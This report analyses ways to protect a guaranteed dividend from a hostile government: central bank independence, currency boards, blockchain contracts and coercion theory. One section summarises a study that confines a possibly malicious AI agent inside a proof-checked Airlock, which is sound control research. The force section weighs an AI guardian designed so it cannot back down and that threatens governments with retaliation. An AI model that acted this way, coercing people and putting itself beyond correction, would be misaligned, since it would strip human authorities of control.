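Rogoff's solution assumes that the government will leave the tough banker alone. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), McCallum argues that if nothing binds the government to its promise of low inflation, nothing binds it to its contract with the central bank either, so such arrangements "merely relocate" the temptation to inflate. Once the public has set wages and prices expecting low inflation, the government still gains by letting the bank inflate.

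Rogoff had already considered a blunter version of this criticism, in which the central bank is a "mere veil" that the government would overrule as soon as the bank did something the government really disliked. He replied that laws take time to change, so a central bank can be useful even if the legislature can revoke its charter, provided that revoking it takes longer than the government's gain from surprise inflation lasts. But somebody in the legislature has to want the delay, because, as Rogoff notes, nobody would use the procedures for stalling if everybody agreed to overrule the bank.

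Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) develop this reply in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*. They argue that political institutions can make a delegation contract slow to renegotiate, reduce the gains from renegotiating, or prevent it altogether. They offer the ECB as an example of credible delegation. Every member state would have to ratify a new treaty to change the ECB's statute in any important way.

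McCallum seems right that delegation alone creates no commitment, and Giordani and Spagnolo seem right that other institutions can supply it. The protection depends on how many people must agree before a government can undo the arrangement. If one parliament can dismiss the guardian by ordinary majority, the guardian is about as well protected as the dividend would have been without a guardian.

A central bank may have to promise less if nothing outside it enforces the promise. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* models a bank whose only penalty for cheating is that later central banks will also behave badly. When this penalty is too mild, the best available rule allows higher and less stable inflation than a perfectly enforced rule would. Similarly, a weakly protected guardian might do better to promise $6,000 that it can reliably deliver than $10,000 that it can deliver only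 until the next crisis.

### Dismissals in Turkey and the United States

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors of Turkey's central bank between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the last, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate from 17 to 19 percent. Ağbal's successor had cut it to 14 percent by the end of 2021, although inflation was rising. The lira lost over 40 percent of its value against the dollar that year, and official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. This hurt the public more than Erdoğan, who won re-election in 2023 and only then appointed people who would raise rates sharply.

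The United States has come closer to a real test of legal protection. In August 2025 President Donald Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the board. Cook denied the allegations and sued. She says Trump wanted her gone because she wouldn't cut interest rates to please him. According to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, no president had tried to fire a sitting governor before.

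The Supreme Court voted five to four on 29 June 2026 to leave Cook in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that courts can review a president's reasons, that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that the law protecting governors is constitutional. The justices did not decide whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would justify dismissal.

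Trump then set about meeting the Court's conditions. In October he appointed a committee of three officials from his own administration to hold a hearing on Cook. On 17 November her lawyers said she would not attend, calling the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). The White House has threatened to go ahead without her.

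By then the law had kept Cook in her job for fifteen months, without settling whether she would keep it. In September the Federal Reserve even raised interest rates, under a chairman whom Trump had appointed in May. This evidence seems to support Rogoff's reply to the "mere veil" criticism fairly well. Also, if Trump had removed one governor, a majority of the board would have remained, whereas Erdoğan could change Turkish policy by replacing one person.

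An agency that ran a dividend might not get the same protection. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on the day of the Cook decision, the Court ruled in a separate case that presidents can dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. The majority in Cook's case justified the Fed's exception by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the country's early leaders had kept largely free of political control. A dividend agency has no such precedent, so American founders of a guardian would probably need a constitutional amendment to protect its operators, or would have to put it inside the central bank. Congress could still repeal the central bank's own protection.

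### What a guardian could earn by issuing money

Seigniorage is the profit from issuing money that costs almost nothing to make. It depends on the size of the monetary base, which is cash plus the deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank. In the running example, GDP is $1tn. If the base is 10 percent of GDP, or $100bn, and grows by 5 percent a year, the guardian can give away $5bn of new money. That is $500 for each of the 10 million residents, a twentieth of the $10,000 dividend.

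The guardian could issue money faster, but people would then hold less of it. Suppose output is constant, prices rise as fast as the monetary base, and each extra percentage point of inflation reduces the real value of the money people hold by about 1 percent. Economists often use this form of money demand to study hyperinflation, though the size of the reduction varies from country to country. The growth rates below compound continuously, so at 100 percent, prices rise to 2.7 times their starting level in a year.

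| Growth of the base per year | Base as a share of GDP | Yearly revenue | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | $5bn | $500 |
| 20% | 8.6% | $17bn | $1,720 |
| 50% | 6.4% | $32bn | $3,190 |
| 100% | 3.9% | $39bn | $3,870 |
| 200% | 1.4% | $28bn | $2,850 |

On these assumptions, the guardian can raise at most about two-fifths of the dividend, and trying to do so would wreck the currency. Residents would also lose part of the gain, because inflation would reduce the value of the cash they already held.

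Rapid economic growth would let the guardian issue more money without raising prices. If machines made the economy grow by 30 percent a year, and people wanted to hold money in proportion to GDP, it could issue $30bn in the first year and $111bn five years later, enough to cover the original dividend. But residents would presumably expect the dividend to grow with the economy, and seigniorage would still supply only 3 percent of GDP. Trade between machines may also need very little cash.

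### Cutting a government off from its money

An issuer can do more harm by withholding money than by creating it. Central banks usually hold the government's account and lend to commercial banks in a panic. A guardian with these powers could refuse to process the treasury's payments, or to lend to the banks, until the government resumed the dividend.

Greece experienced something like this in 2015, during a dispute with its creditors over the terms of a rescue. On 28 June the ECB declined to raise its limit on emergency loans to Greek banks, which were losing deposits quickly. The government closed the banks and restricted cash withdrawals to €60 a day. A week later 61 percent of voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, and eight days after that the government accepted terms that were at least as harsh. Pressure from the ECB, a currency issuer outside the country, helped cause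 this reversal, as did Greece's need for new loans.

The pressure on Greece worked because most Greeks wanted to keep the euro and the government cared what would happen to them if they lost it. Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, was less responsive to this kind of pressure. Panama has used the US dollar since 1904, and in March 1988 the United States froze the Panamanian government's assets in America and cut off the country's supply of dollars. Panama's banks closed for about two months and output fell by more than a tenth that year, but Noriega stayed in power until American troops invaded in December 1989.

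A domestic issuer would also be vulnerable to the state's influence over which currency people accept. People accept a currency largely because they expect others to accept it, and the state does a lot to create that expectation by deciding which money settles a tax bill and, through legal tender laws, which money creditors must take for debts. A hostile government could announce that from next month it would collect taxes only in a new currency, order the banks to convert every account, and pay its own suppliers in the new money. In a society without wages, the main taxpayers would be the owners of machines, and they would need the new currency at once. The guardian could go on issuing the old currency, but each month's dividend would buy less.

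Currencies have occasionally survived without a government's support. In 1993 Iraq cancelled its old 25-dinar notes, but people in the Kurdish north kept using them for another ten years, and they came to be worth far more than their replacements. Somalis continued to use their shilling after the state collapsed in 1991. But Baghdad had lost control of the Kurdish north, and Somalia had no working government. A hostile government that still collects taxes could replace the guardian's money much more easily.

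### Argentina's convertibility law

Founders who don't trust a central bank could tie the currency to something the government can't create. Argentina did this in 1991, after two years in which annual inflation had exceeded 2,000 percent. Its Convertibility Law required the central bank to exchange the national currency for dollars at a fixed rate, which from 1992 was one peso per dollar, and to hold enough reserves to cover the monetary base. This system resembled a currency board, which may issue local money only against foreign reserves, but it was a little looser because some of the government's own dollar bonds counted as reserves.

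At first the law worked well. Inflation fell below 5 percent within three years, and the peg survived a run on the banks in 1995. Argentines came to hold most of their savings in dollars at local banks. Then a recession began in 1998, and Brazil's devaluation in January 1999 made Argentine exports less competitive. Argentina could neither devalue nor print money to pay its bills. By 2001 unemployment was around 18 percent and lenders were demanding very high interest rates.

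In July 2001 the government tried to save the peg by cutting public salaries and pensions by up to 13 percent. Provinces that had run out of pesos paid their staff in small-denomination bonds, such as the *patacón* issued by the province of Buenos Aires. Shops accepted these bonds partly because people could use them to pay provincial taxes. The provinces had found another way to issue money while the rule about pesos was still in force.

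In September 2001, as Argentines withdrew their money from the banks, a new law declared the remaining deposits untouchable. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December after deadly riots, and an interim successor stopped payment on the foreign debt. In January 2002 Congress ended the peso's one-to-one convertibility with the dollar. In February the government converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 pesos per dollar and most dollar loans at 1.00.

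By the middle of the year a dollar cost about 3.5 pesos. A $10,000 deposit had become 14,000 pesos, worth $4,000, plus a later adjustment for inflation, while a $10,000 debt had become pesos worth less than $3,000 before any such adjustment.

The designers of convertibility had relied on a large L, the loss from breaking the promise. They reasoned that because so many contracts were in dollars, breaking the peg would bankrupt firms and destroy confidence in the banks, so no sane government would do it. But only the additional loss from breaking a promise deters a government. By December 2001 the run on the banks had already done much of the damage, so L had shrunk. B, the benefit of breaking the promise, had grown, because keeping it would have meant further cuts with no clear end. Any guarantee whose penalty is an economic crisis stops deterring once the crisis has arrived for another reason.

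Argentina's central bank later had a narrower fight over its reserves. In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered it by decree to hand over $6.6bn to pay the government's debts. The bank's president, Martín Redrado, did not transfer the money, and she dismissed him in January 2010 without the congressional advice the law required. A judge reinstated him the next day and blocked the transfer, but he resigned by the end of the month. On 1 March, after the law had delayed her by two and a half months, the president replaced her decree with new ones, and under Redrado's successor the bank moved the money almost immediately. In 2012 Congress rewrote the bank's charter so that it could lend more to the treasury.

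### Other commitments under pressure

Before the Second World War, governments usually promised sound money by adopting the gold standard, which committed them to exchange their currency for a fixed weight of gold. Britain abandoned it in September 1931, and Parliament passed the necessary law in a single day. The Bank of England was losing reserves quickly, navy sailors had refused orders over pay cuts, and unemployment was above 20 percent. Few politicians wanted the higher interest rates that might have kept the pound on gold.

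The United States began to leave the gold standard in 1933, and John Perry lost his claim to gold as a result. France and Switzerland stayed on it until 1936. The countries that left early generally recovered sooner, so the penalty governments had feared was smaller than they had expected. This probably made it easier for others to leave.

Zimbabwe seemed to make a stronger commitment by giving up its own currency. Hyperinflation had made the Zimbabwean dollar worthless, and from 2009 people used US dollars and other foreign money instead. The government couldn't print foreign money, but it still ran the central bank and regulated commercial banks. As its deficits grew, it paid for them with electronic bank balances that it called US dollars, although there were far too few real dollars to back them. In 2016 the central bank added "bond notes", which it declared equal in value to the US dollar.

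In February 2019 the government turned these balances and notes into a separate currency, which began trading officially at 2.5 to the dollar. An account that had held $1,000 on paper was now worth $400. In June the government banned foreign money from most domestic payments. Annual inflation passed 800 percent the following year.

Other commitments have lasted. Hong Kong has run a currency board against the US dollar since 1983. Speculators attacked it in the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998, and the overnight interest rate between banks briefly reached 280 percent. Prices then fell for more than five years as the economy adjusted. Hong Kong kept the peg throughout, with the help of very large reserves.

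Bulgaria adopted a currency board in July 1997, after a banking crisis and a short hyperinflation. The law barred the central bank from lending to the government. Later governments mostly kept public debt low, and the board survived the 2009 recession. In January 2026 Bulgaria joined the euro at the exchange rate the board had maintained.

Ecuador replaced its currency with the US dollar in 2000, during a financial collapse. The president who announced the change lost office within two weeks, but his successors kept the dollar. One of them was Rafael Correa, an economist who had criticised the policy and who governed for ten years from 2007. His government defaulted on foreign bonds and had the central bank lend it billions of dollars. It also started a state-run electronic money system, but few people used it and the next government closed it.

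| Country | Commitment | Government finances under stress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Gold, restored in 1925 | Heavy war debt, budget cuts | Left in 1931 |
| Argentina | One peso per dollar by law | Rising debt, no willing lenders | Ended in 2002 |
| Zimbabwe | Foreign currencies from 2009 | Large deficits, little foreign credit | Own currency again in 2019 |
| Hong Kong | Currency board from 1983 | Very large reserves | Still in force |
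| Bulgaria | Currency board from 1997 | Low public debt | Replaced by the euro in 2026 |
| Ecuador | US dollar from 2000 | Weak, with bond defaults | Still in force |

### Why some commitments lasted

Money in the treasury explains much of the difference. The governments of Hong Kong and Bulgaria rarely had a pressing reason to break their promises, because they could pay their bills without creating money. Argentina and Zimbabwe had run out of other ways to pay. In the binding condition, B stayed small where the promises held and became very large where they collapsed.

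Ecuador fits this pattern less well, because its government was often short of cash. But it twice imposed losses on foreign bondholders rather than change the currency, and oil exports brought in a steady supply of dollars. Dollarisation was also popular. Ecuadorians had lost their savings under the old currency, so a president who brought it back would have alarmed almost everyone with a bank account.

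Outside support can replace some of this domestic support. Bulgarian politicians wanted to join the euro and would have damaged their chances by abandoning the board. Bosnia's board came from a peace settlement that foreigners helped to write and police. But six or seven cases are too few to separate these influences properly. A good currency board may also partly cause low debt, since a government that can't print money has more reason to be careful about borrowing.

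Economists sometimes claim that giving up an instrument binds a government more firmly than a rule about how to use it. The best pair of cases for this is Argentina, which pegged its peso to the dollar, and Ecuador, which adopted the dollar itself. Argentines still used pesos, so Congress could change the currency's value with one law. To leave the dollar, Ecuador would have to print new notes, convert millions of accounts and persuade people to give up dollars that they could hide at home. Depositors would see the change coming and empty their accounts first.

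After Zimbabwe gave up its own currency, its government could still make banks record balances that didn't correspond to real dollars, and over several years it turned these into a new currency. Giving up a currency therefore seems to bind a government better than a rule does, mainly because it makes a breach slower and more visible. But the state can still create a replacement, and a government under enough pressure may think a bad replacement is better than none.

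The dividend would benefit from this kind of protection even if the guardian never issued any money. If founders fixed the dividend in the national currency, a hostile government could reduce its value through inflation without missing a payment. At 20 percent inflation, $10,000 would have the buying power of about $4,800 after four years. Linking the payment to a price index would help only if the index was accurate. From 2007, Argentina's government published inflation figures well below what independent economists measured.

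The founders could instead promise the dividend in a major foreign currency and pay it from assets held abroad. The government could then neither print the money nor reduce its value, though it could still force residents' foreign-currency bank deposits into local currency at a below-market rate, as Argentina did in 2002.

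## Payments made by blockchain code

A government can convert foreign-currency deposits by decree because it can give orders to the banks that hold them. A blockchain is a shared ledger, copied on thousands of computers in many countries, that lets people hold and send money without a bank. Programs stored on the ledger, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. If the founders put the dividend into such a program, a hostile government might have no manager to dismiss.

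Oren Perez, whose Verfassungsblog essay describes the climate bodies of Britain and New Zealand, calls this strategy algorithmic constitutionalization. He compares it to speed bumps, which a later mayor has to dig up, whereas a speed limit only has to be repealed. His example in code is stickK, a website where people pledge money they lose if they miss a goal. Users, or referees they choose, currently report the results. Perez imagines a stricter version in which sensors check the results and nobody can cancel the pledge.

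### One monthly payment

On Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, each person's account has a public address and a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who knows it spend the account's money. Validators, who have put up some of Ethereum's currency (ether) as collateral, take turns adding a block of transactions to the ledger every 12 seconds. A smart contract has an address but no private key, so money leaves it only as its code provides. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US appeals court ruling (Willett, 2024), distinguishes mutable contracts, which somebody can still change, from immutable ones, which nobody can ever change or remove, including the developers who made them immutable.

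In the running example, each of the 10 million residents should receive $833 a month, or $8.3bn in total. One resident's payment for June might go as follows:

1. The contract holds the money as tokens, which are units of value recorded on the ledger.
2. On 1 June the guardian sends a transaction that opens the month's payments, because a contract can't start itself.
3. A validator includes the transaction in a block.
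4. The contract reads any outside facts it needs, such as a price index, from an oracle, a service that posts data to the ledger.
5. The resident claims the payment by phone, and the contract checks that the claim comes from a living person who hasn't already claimed for June.
6. The contract moves 833 tokens to the resident's address.
7. The resident exchanges the tokens for food and rent.

### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

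Residents would want tokens with a steady value, and the obvious choice is a stablecoin, whose issuer keeps dollars in reserve and promises to redeem each token for one dollar. But the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze their tokens at any address. Tether had frozen more than $2.5bn by mid-2025, often at the request of police. When it froze about $28m held by the Russian exchange Garantex in March 2025, Garantex suspended its services the same day. A contract that holds stablecoins therefore depends on the issuer and its host state much as a foreign trust depends on its custodian.

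Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so a state that wants to take them needs the keys. In 2022 US agents seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6bn, that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex, after finding the keys in an encrypted file in a suspect's online storage. If the guardian kept one key to the whole fund, police who seized its computers might get the fund too. Splitting the key among several holders would help, as would a contract that gives nobody a key to the principal. But currencies without issuers are volatile. A dividend fixed in bitcoin would have lost over three-quarters of its buying power between November 2021 and November 2022.

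### Keeping a transaction out of the ledger

A government could also try to stop validators from recording the payment. Most Ethereum validators get their blocks from specialised builders through intermediaries called relays. In August 2022, the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service for hiding payments, and several relays then promised to leave out any transaction that involved it.

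They largely kept that promise. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that these relays let some sanctioned transactions through, but in a much smaller share of blocks than other relays did. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of the same market, a single relay carried nearly 80 percent of Ethereum's blocks. Yet sanctioned transactions waited a median of only 14.93 seconds, against 8.87 seconds for others, a difference residents wouldn't notice in their June payments. The delay was short because a transaction needs only one willing validator.

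A richer or more determined government could bribe validators to leave out the guardian's transaction. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) estimates the cost from 194 million Ethereum transactions recorded in late 2025. Ethereum's developers plan a mechanism called FOCIL, under which validators list transactions that the next block must include. Even with FOCIL, keeping an ordinary transaction out for two minutes, or ten blocks, would cost a median of €15.40. The paper's own design would raise this to €141. At the FOCIL rate of €1.54 a block, keeping the guardian's transaction out for 30 days would cost about €330,000, a tiny fraction of the $8.3bn the government wants to withhold.

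The guardian could respond by offering validators a higher fee. If they take the better offer, the government would have to outbid the guardian in all 216,000 blocks to keep up a 30-day blockade, because the guardian needs to win only one. A fee of €10,000 would raise the cost of the blockade to over €2bn. Ten million residents couldn't each pay that fee to make a claim, so it would be better for the contract to send the money in large batches.

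This calculation assumes the government has to pay, but it may be able to give orders instead. On BNB Smart Chain, a rival network, only approved builders can bid to fill a block, so a state would have far fewer companies to pressure there. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that these builders routinely drop valid transactions that would reduce their profits.

### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

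Tornado Cash is the best test so far of what a state can do to code that nobody controls. A user deposits a fixed sum, say 100 ether, in a shared pool and receives a secret password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address, and the ledger doesn't show which deposit it came from. In 2020 the developers gave up control of the pools in a ceremony with over 1,100 participants. Two years later the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from using the service. According to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, OFAC justified the ban by alleging that criminals had laundered over $7bn through the service, including more than $455m stolen by North Korean hackers.

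The code kept running, but most of its users left. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, collected records of every deposit and withdrawal on three blockchains up to June 2025. Within a month of the sanctions, activity on each had fallen by more than 90 percent. Ethereum had averaged over 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week before settling in the low hundreds. The pools for the largest sums shrank fastest.

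A dividend contract would probably lose fewer users than Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash hides each user among the others, so every departure makes it less useful to those who remain, but $833 is worth the same to a resident however many neighbours claim it. Residents without wages would also have a stronger reason to risk breaking the law. But their own government could punish them much more easily than the US Treasury could punish an anonymous user abroad.

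Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 the appeals court ruled for them. The law let the Treasury block foreigners' "property", and Judge Willett reasoned that nobody can own a contract if nobody can control it or keep others from using it. He added that the sanctions weren't stopping the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. Levin and colleagues point out that the court left open whether the Treasury could block contracts that can still be changed.

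OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, but the Treasury didn't concede the legal point. It said "We have exercised our discretion" (WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025) and told the trial court that the case was now moot (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real rebound in use over the next three months.

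States can also prosecute the people behind the code. A Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024. A New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. Prosecutors wanted to retry him on those charges in October 2026, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. A hostile government could arrest anyone who ran the dividend's website or supplied its data.

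### Facts from outside the ledger

Tornado Cash could become immutable because its pools only had to check a password. A dividend contract, by contrast, needs current records of who is alive, who has just been born and who has already claimed. The list of residents has to change every day, so some person or system must have the power to change it, and that power makes them a target.

If the contract relied on the government's own register, the government could remove its opponents or add false residents. With a million false names on the list, the monthly payment would fall from $833 to $758, and the government would collect the difference. Similarly, an oracle that copies official inflation figures will copy false ones too.

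Engineers have tried to do without a state register by using "proof of personhood", which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. The best-known scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. It scans people's irises, checks that each pattern has not been registered before, and gives them tokens. It had enrolled over 12 million people by mid-2025.

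Governments have had little trouble stopping the scans. Kenya suspended them in August 2023, and in May 2025 a court there ordered the company to delete the data it had collected. Spain's data protection agency ordered a halt in March 2024. Brazil's regulator banned payment for scans in January 2025, on the grounds that the money could compromise people's consent. These authorities were worried about privacy and did not object to people receiving an income. A government that wanted to stop a dividend could use the same powers, and could also search homes for the scanners.

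People already enrolled in the scheme might keep receiving money after a ban on scanning. But children born later would get nothing, and people who lost their keys might have no way to prove who they were. The contract would also need to repeat its checks, or relatives could keep collecting payments for the dead. The ban would therefore cut off more residents each year, even if the government never interfered with the contract.

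### Spending the tokens

A resident with 833 tokens still has to buy groceries, and the government can forbid shops to accept tokens and banks to exchange them. It can also read the ledger, which shows every payment from the dividend contract, and match addresses to names. In an extreme case it can shut down the internet, as Iran did in June 2025.

People find ways around bans of this kind. Nigeria's central bank barred banks from serving cryptocurrency exchanges in February 2021. Nigerians kept trading directly with each other, and the central bank lifted the ban in December 2023. Some residents could presumably do the same with their dividend, at a price. If money changers charged 30 percent for the risk, $833 would buy $583 worth of goods.

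It is harder to believe that a whole population could live on tokens. The government could pressure landlords, supermarkets and power companies to refuse them, because these businesses have fixed premises and licences to lose, and in an automated economy a few large firms might run most of them. Neighbours might still be able to trade tokens with each other, but the government could make it nearly impossible to pay rent with them.

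Existing token incomes are far too small to test this. GoodDollar, which the trading company eToro launched in 2020, pays a daily sum to people who pass a face scan. It has paid several hundred thousand people, but a day's claim has typically been worth about a cent, compared with $27 a day for the dividend in the running example.

Circles, which also began in 2020, has no fund behind it. Each member issues a personal currency at a rate of one token an hour, and balances shrink by about 7 percent a year, so a member who never spent anything would end up with around 120,000 tokens. Members choose whose tokens they will accept, which gives some protection against fake accounts because a false identity that nobody trusts can issue tokens but can't spend them. The income is therefore worth only what other members will give for it. In a pilot in Berlin, the organisers subsidised businesses that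 accepted the tokens. Neither project has faced a government determined to stop it.

### Who can change the code

Even an immutable contract depends on people continuing to run the ledger it is written on. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50m. The code had run as written, but a month later most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could withdraw it. Those who objected kept running the old ledger as Ethereum Classic.

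The reversal required broad agreement among people in many countries, which a single hostile government would struggle to get. But it also produced two copies of the ledger. If that happened to a ledger used to pay a dividend in stablecoins, there would be two sets of tokens but only one reserve of dollars, and the issuer would decide which set to honour.

The flaw in The DAO is also a good reason to keep contracts correctable. Perez wants designers to build "release/break mechanisms" into any arrangement meant to bind later generations, and thinks this is probably most important for code. Courts, parliaments and civil disobedience can soften or overturn an ordinary law, but they have much less effect on a program that runs automatically and can't be changed. He also wants stricter deliberation before anyone creates such a lock-in, and wants it to consider the interests of future generations.

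A release mechanism gives a hostile government something to capture, and it may also weaken the contract's legal position. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that adding a way to upgrade a contract could expose it to the sanctions powers that the appeals court had ruled out for immutable code. The founders could reduce the risk of capture by requiring, for example, two votes of all the residents a year apart. A government with lasting public support could then end the dividend. Perez would probably approve, since he is uneasy about limiting later generations' choices, but the founders would be making a weaker promise than they intended.

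### Proof-carrying contracts

A fixed program also can't decide what to do when a bank raises its fees or a flood cuts off a province. An AI guardian could, but the residents would then have to trust its decisions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to let an AI agent choose its own actions within limits it cannot break. The agent works inside a sealed software environment, the Airlock, which holds the money and the passwords. To act, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

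Let s be the present state of affairs and C(s) the claim that the contract's clauses hold in that state. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to an agreed model, an action with details i could lead from s to s′, either during the action or at its end. The agent must prove that

for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

It must prove this for every state s that satisfies the clauses and fits what it can currently see. It must also show that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise it could get approval for an action that the model doesn't cover, since a claim about all outcomes is trivially true when there are none.

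Suppose a clause limits June's spending to $8.3bn and the guardian has already spent $8.2bn. It then tries to send another $95m through a bank whose fee could be up to $10m. The total could reach $8.305bn, so there is no valid proof that the payment stays within the limit, and the Airlock blocks it even though nobody wrote a rule about bank fees. The guardian can send a little less or find a cheaper bank.

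Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract to its end, even if the agent is malicious. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models include everything that an action might really do.
- The Airlock's own control routine, which starts the contract and supervises it between actions, keeps to the clauses.
- The Airlock's software runs as written.

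These cover only the Airlock's records. Protecting people in the real world also requires that the records stay accurate and that the clauses express what the parties wanted. A seventh assumption, that the agent can act only through the Airlock, makes the others easier to justify for any agent.

The method doesn't require the agent to be honest, so it could be very useful against a guardian that malfunctioned or tried to steal. It protects much less against a hostile government. If police seize the computer and replace its software, the Airlock no longer runs as written. If a bank reports payments it never made, the records are wrong.

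The guarantee also mainly rules out forbidden actions, such as overspending, which a guardian can avoid by paying nobody. The founders could add a clause that every resident must be paid by the first of the month. But when the control routine can no longer keep the clauses, by default it ends the contract in an agreed way, for instance with a refund. That is sensible for a travel booking, the paper's main example, but the founders of a permanent dividend were trying to prevent any ending, even an orderly one.

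### Tokens for things a state can occupy

Suppose the founders issue tokens that represent the assets of the $2.5tn fund and give them to an immutable contract. If a hostile government then occupies one of the fund's data centres at home, the contract can still transfer that data centre's tokens correctly and on time. But the new managers won't send the rent to the contract, so the tokens will only record a claim that nobody honours. For assets abroad, whether a token makes anyone an owner depends on foreign courts and share registers.

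Code can fully secure only assets that exist on the ledger itself, such as bitcoin and ether. At their peak in October 2025, all bitcoins together were worth about $2.5tn, as much as this country's fund. Bitcoins don't produce food or electricity, so the guardian could support the residents with them only by selling them to someone who had goods to offer. In a society where machines make nearly everything, those goods come from farms and factories on some state's territory, and a blockchain contract can't stop that state's police from entering them.

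## Force and the threat of force

Keeping a state's police out of a farm or a data centre requires the ability to stop them or to make their government regret sending them. A guardian with soldiers, or with robots that do soldiers' work, might be able to do either. Threatening takes less effort than fighting, provided the government believes the threat. Coercion means using a threat of harm to change what somebody does, and the harm doesn't have to be violent. A company that threatens to cut off a town's electricity unless the mayor resigns is coercing the town.

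### Deterring and compelling

In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separates deterrence, which uses threats to stop someone from starting something, from what he calls "compellence", which uses threats to make someone act. In his example, a driver can block a road by parking across it, which leaves the next driver to decide whether they collide. It is harder for that next driver to make the parked car move, because she has to approach so fast that she can't stop in time but the parked driver can still get out of the way.

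Someone who wants to deter an opponent can set up a threat and wait indefinitely. The threat can be wildly out of proportion, because nobody carries it out if it works. To compel an opponent, however, one usually has to hurt them until they give in. This takes a deadline and a clear demand, and whoever inflicts the harm must be able to bear doing so for as long as it takes.

A guardian would much rather deter than compel, and whether it can depends partly on how the payments are designed. If the money goes out automatically each month, the government has to act to stop it, and the guardian only has to threaten a response. Alaska's legislature can end the dividend by doing nothing, so a guardian there would have to compel a new payment every year. Once any government has stopped the payments, the guardian has to compel it to restart them.

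Schelling points out that demands for payment over a long period are also hard to enforce, because a government could pay for one month to end the punishment and then stop again. The guardian would need a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to repeat the punishment whenever it liked.

A threat also needs an assurance. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim must see the pain as depending on its own behaviour. Ministers would have to believe that the guardian will leave them alone as long as dividend payments are up to date. If they expect it to turn on them anyway, they have a good reason to attack it first.

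### What makes a threat credible

Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a maker of explosives walks freely past the London police. He carries a bomb with his hand on the trigger, but he explains that the bomb alone wouldn't protect him. The police don't arrest him because they believe he would set it off.

Most governments can't rely on a reputation for madness, because their opponents expect them to reconsider before carrying out a threat that would also harm their own country. One solution is to give up the choice in advance, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. An AI might be unusually good at this, since its designers could try to build a guardian that cannot back down. But the threatened government would have to believe that they had succeeded. It might want to inspect the guardian, and could then learn how to disable it.

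*Deterrence theory*, an encyclopedia article, gives a formula very close to the binding condition. In this report's symbols, with s for the chance that the government's attempt succeeds, a threat deters when

p × L > s × B.

The earlier arithmetic in effect set s to 1. Force can help on both sides of this inequality. The guardian can threaten to retaliate, which raises L, or guard the assets, which lowers s. If guards cut the government's chance of capturing the $2.5tn fund to one in five, its expected gain from trying falls to $500bn.

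A threat to retaliate deters a government only if the guardian can still carry it out after the government strikes first. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines for this reason. Suppose the guardian has three separate means of retaliation, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving a surprise attack. If their chances are independent, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one survives. If all three depend on the same software and the attackers find a flaw in it, that chance could be as low as 50 percent.

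If there is only a 50% chance that the guardian would then choose to act, p falls from 0.875 to about 0.44. A guardian built to look after the residents may well hesitate to start a fight in their cities.

Force can make L very large, since ministers who expect to lose office or their lives may not weigh that loss against money at all.

### Four forced collections

Between 1876 and 1905, foreign creditors and their governments took control of revenue in several weaker states. That control spread furthest in Egypt. Its ruler, Khedive Ismail, stopped paying foreign lenders in 1876 and then accepted a debt commission, the Caisse de la Dette Publique. The commission's European members received the taxes of certain provinces and other revenues directly. Within months, a British and a French controller were supervising the rest of the budget. By 1878 a Briton was finance minister and a Frenchman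 ran public works. Ismail dismissed them in 1879, and the European powers had the Ottoman sultan depose him.

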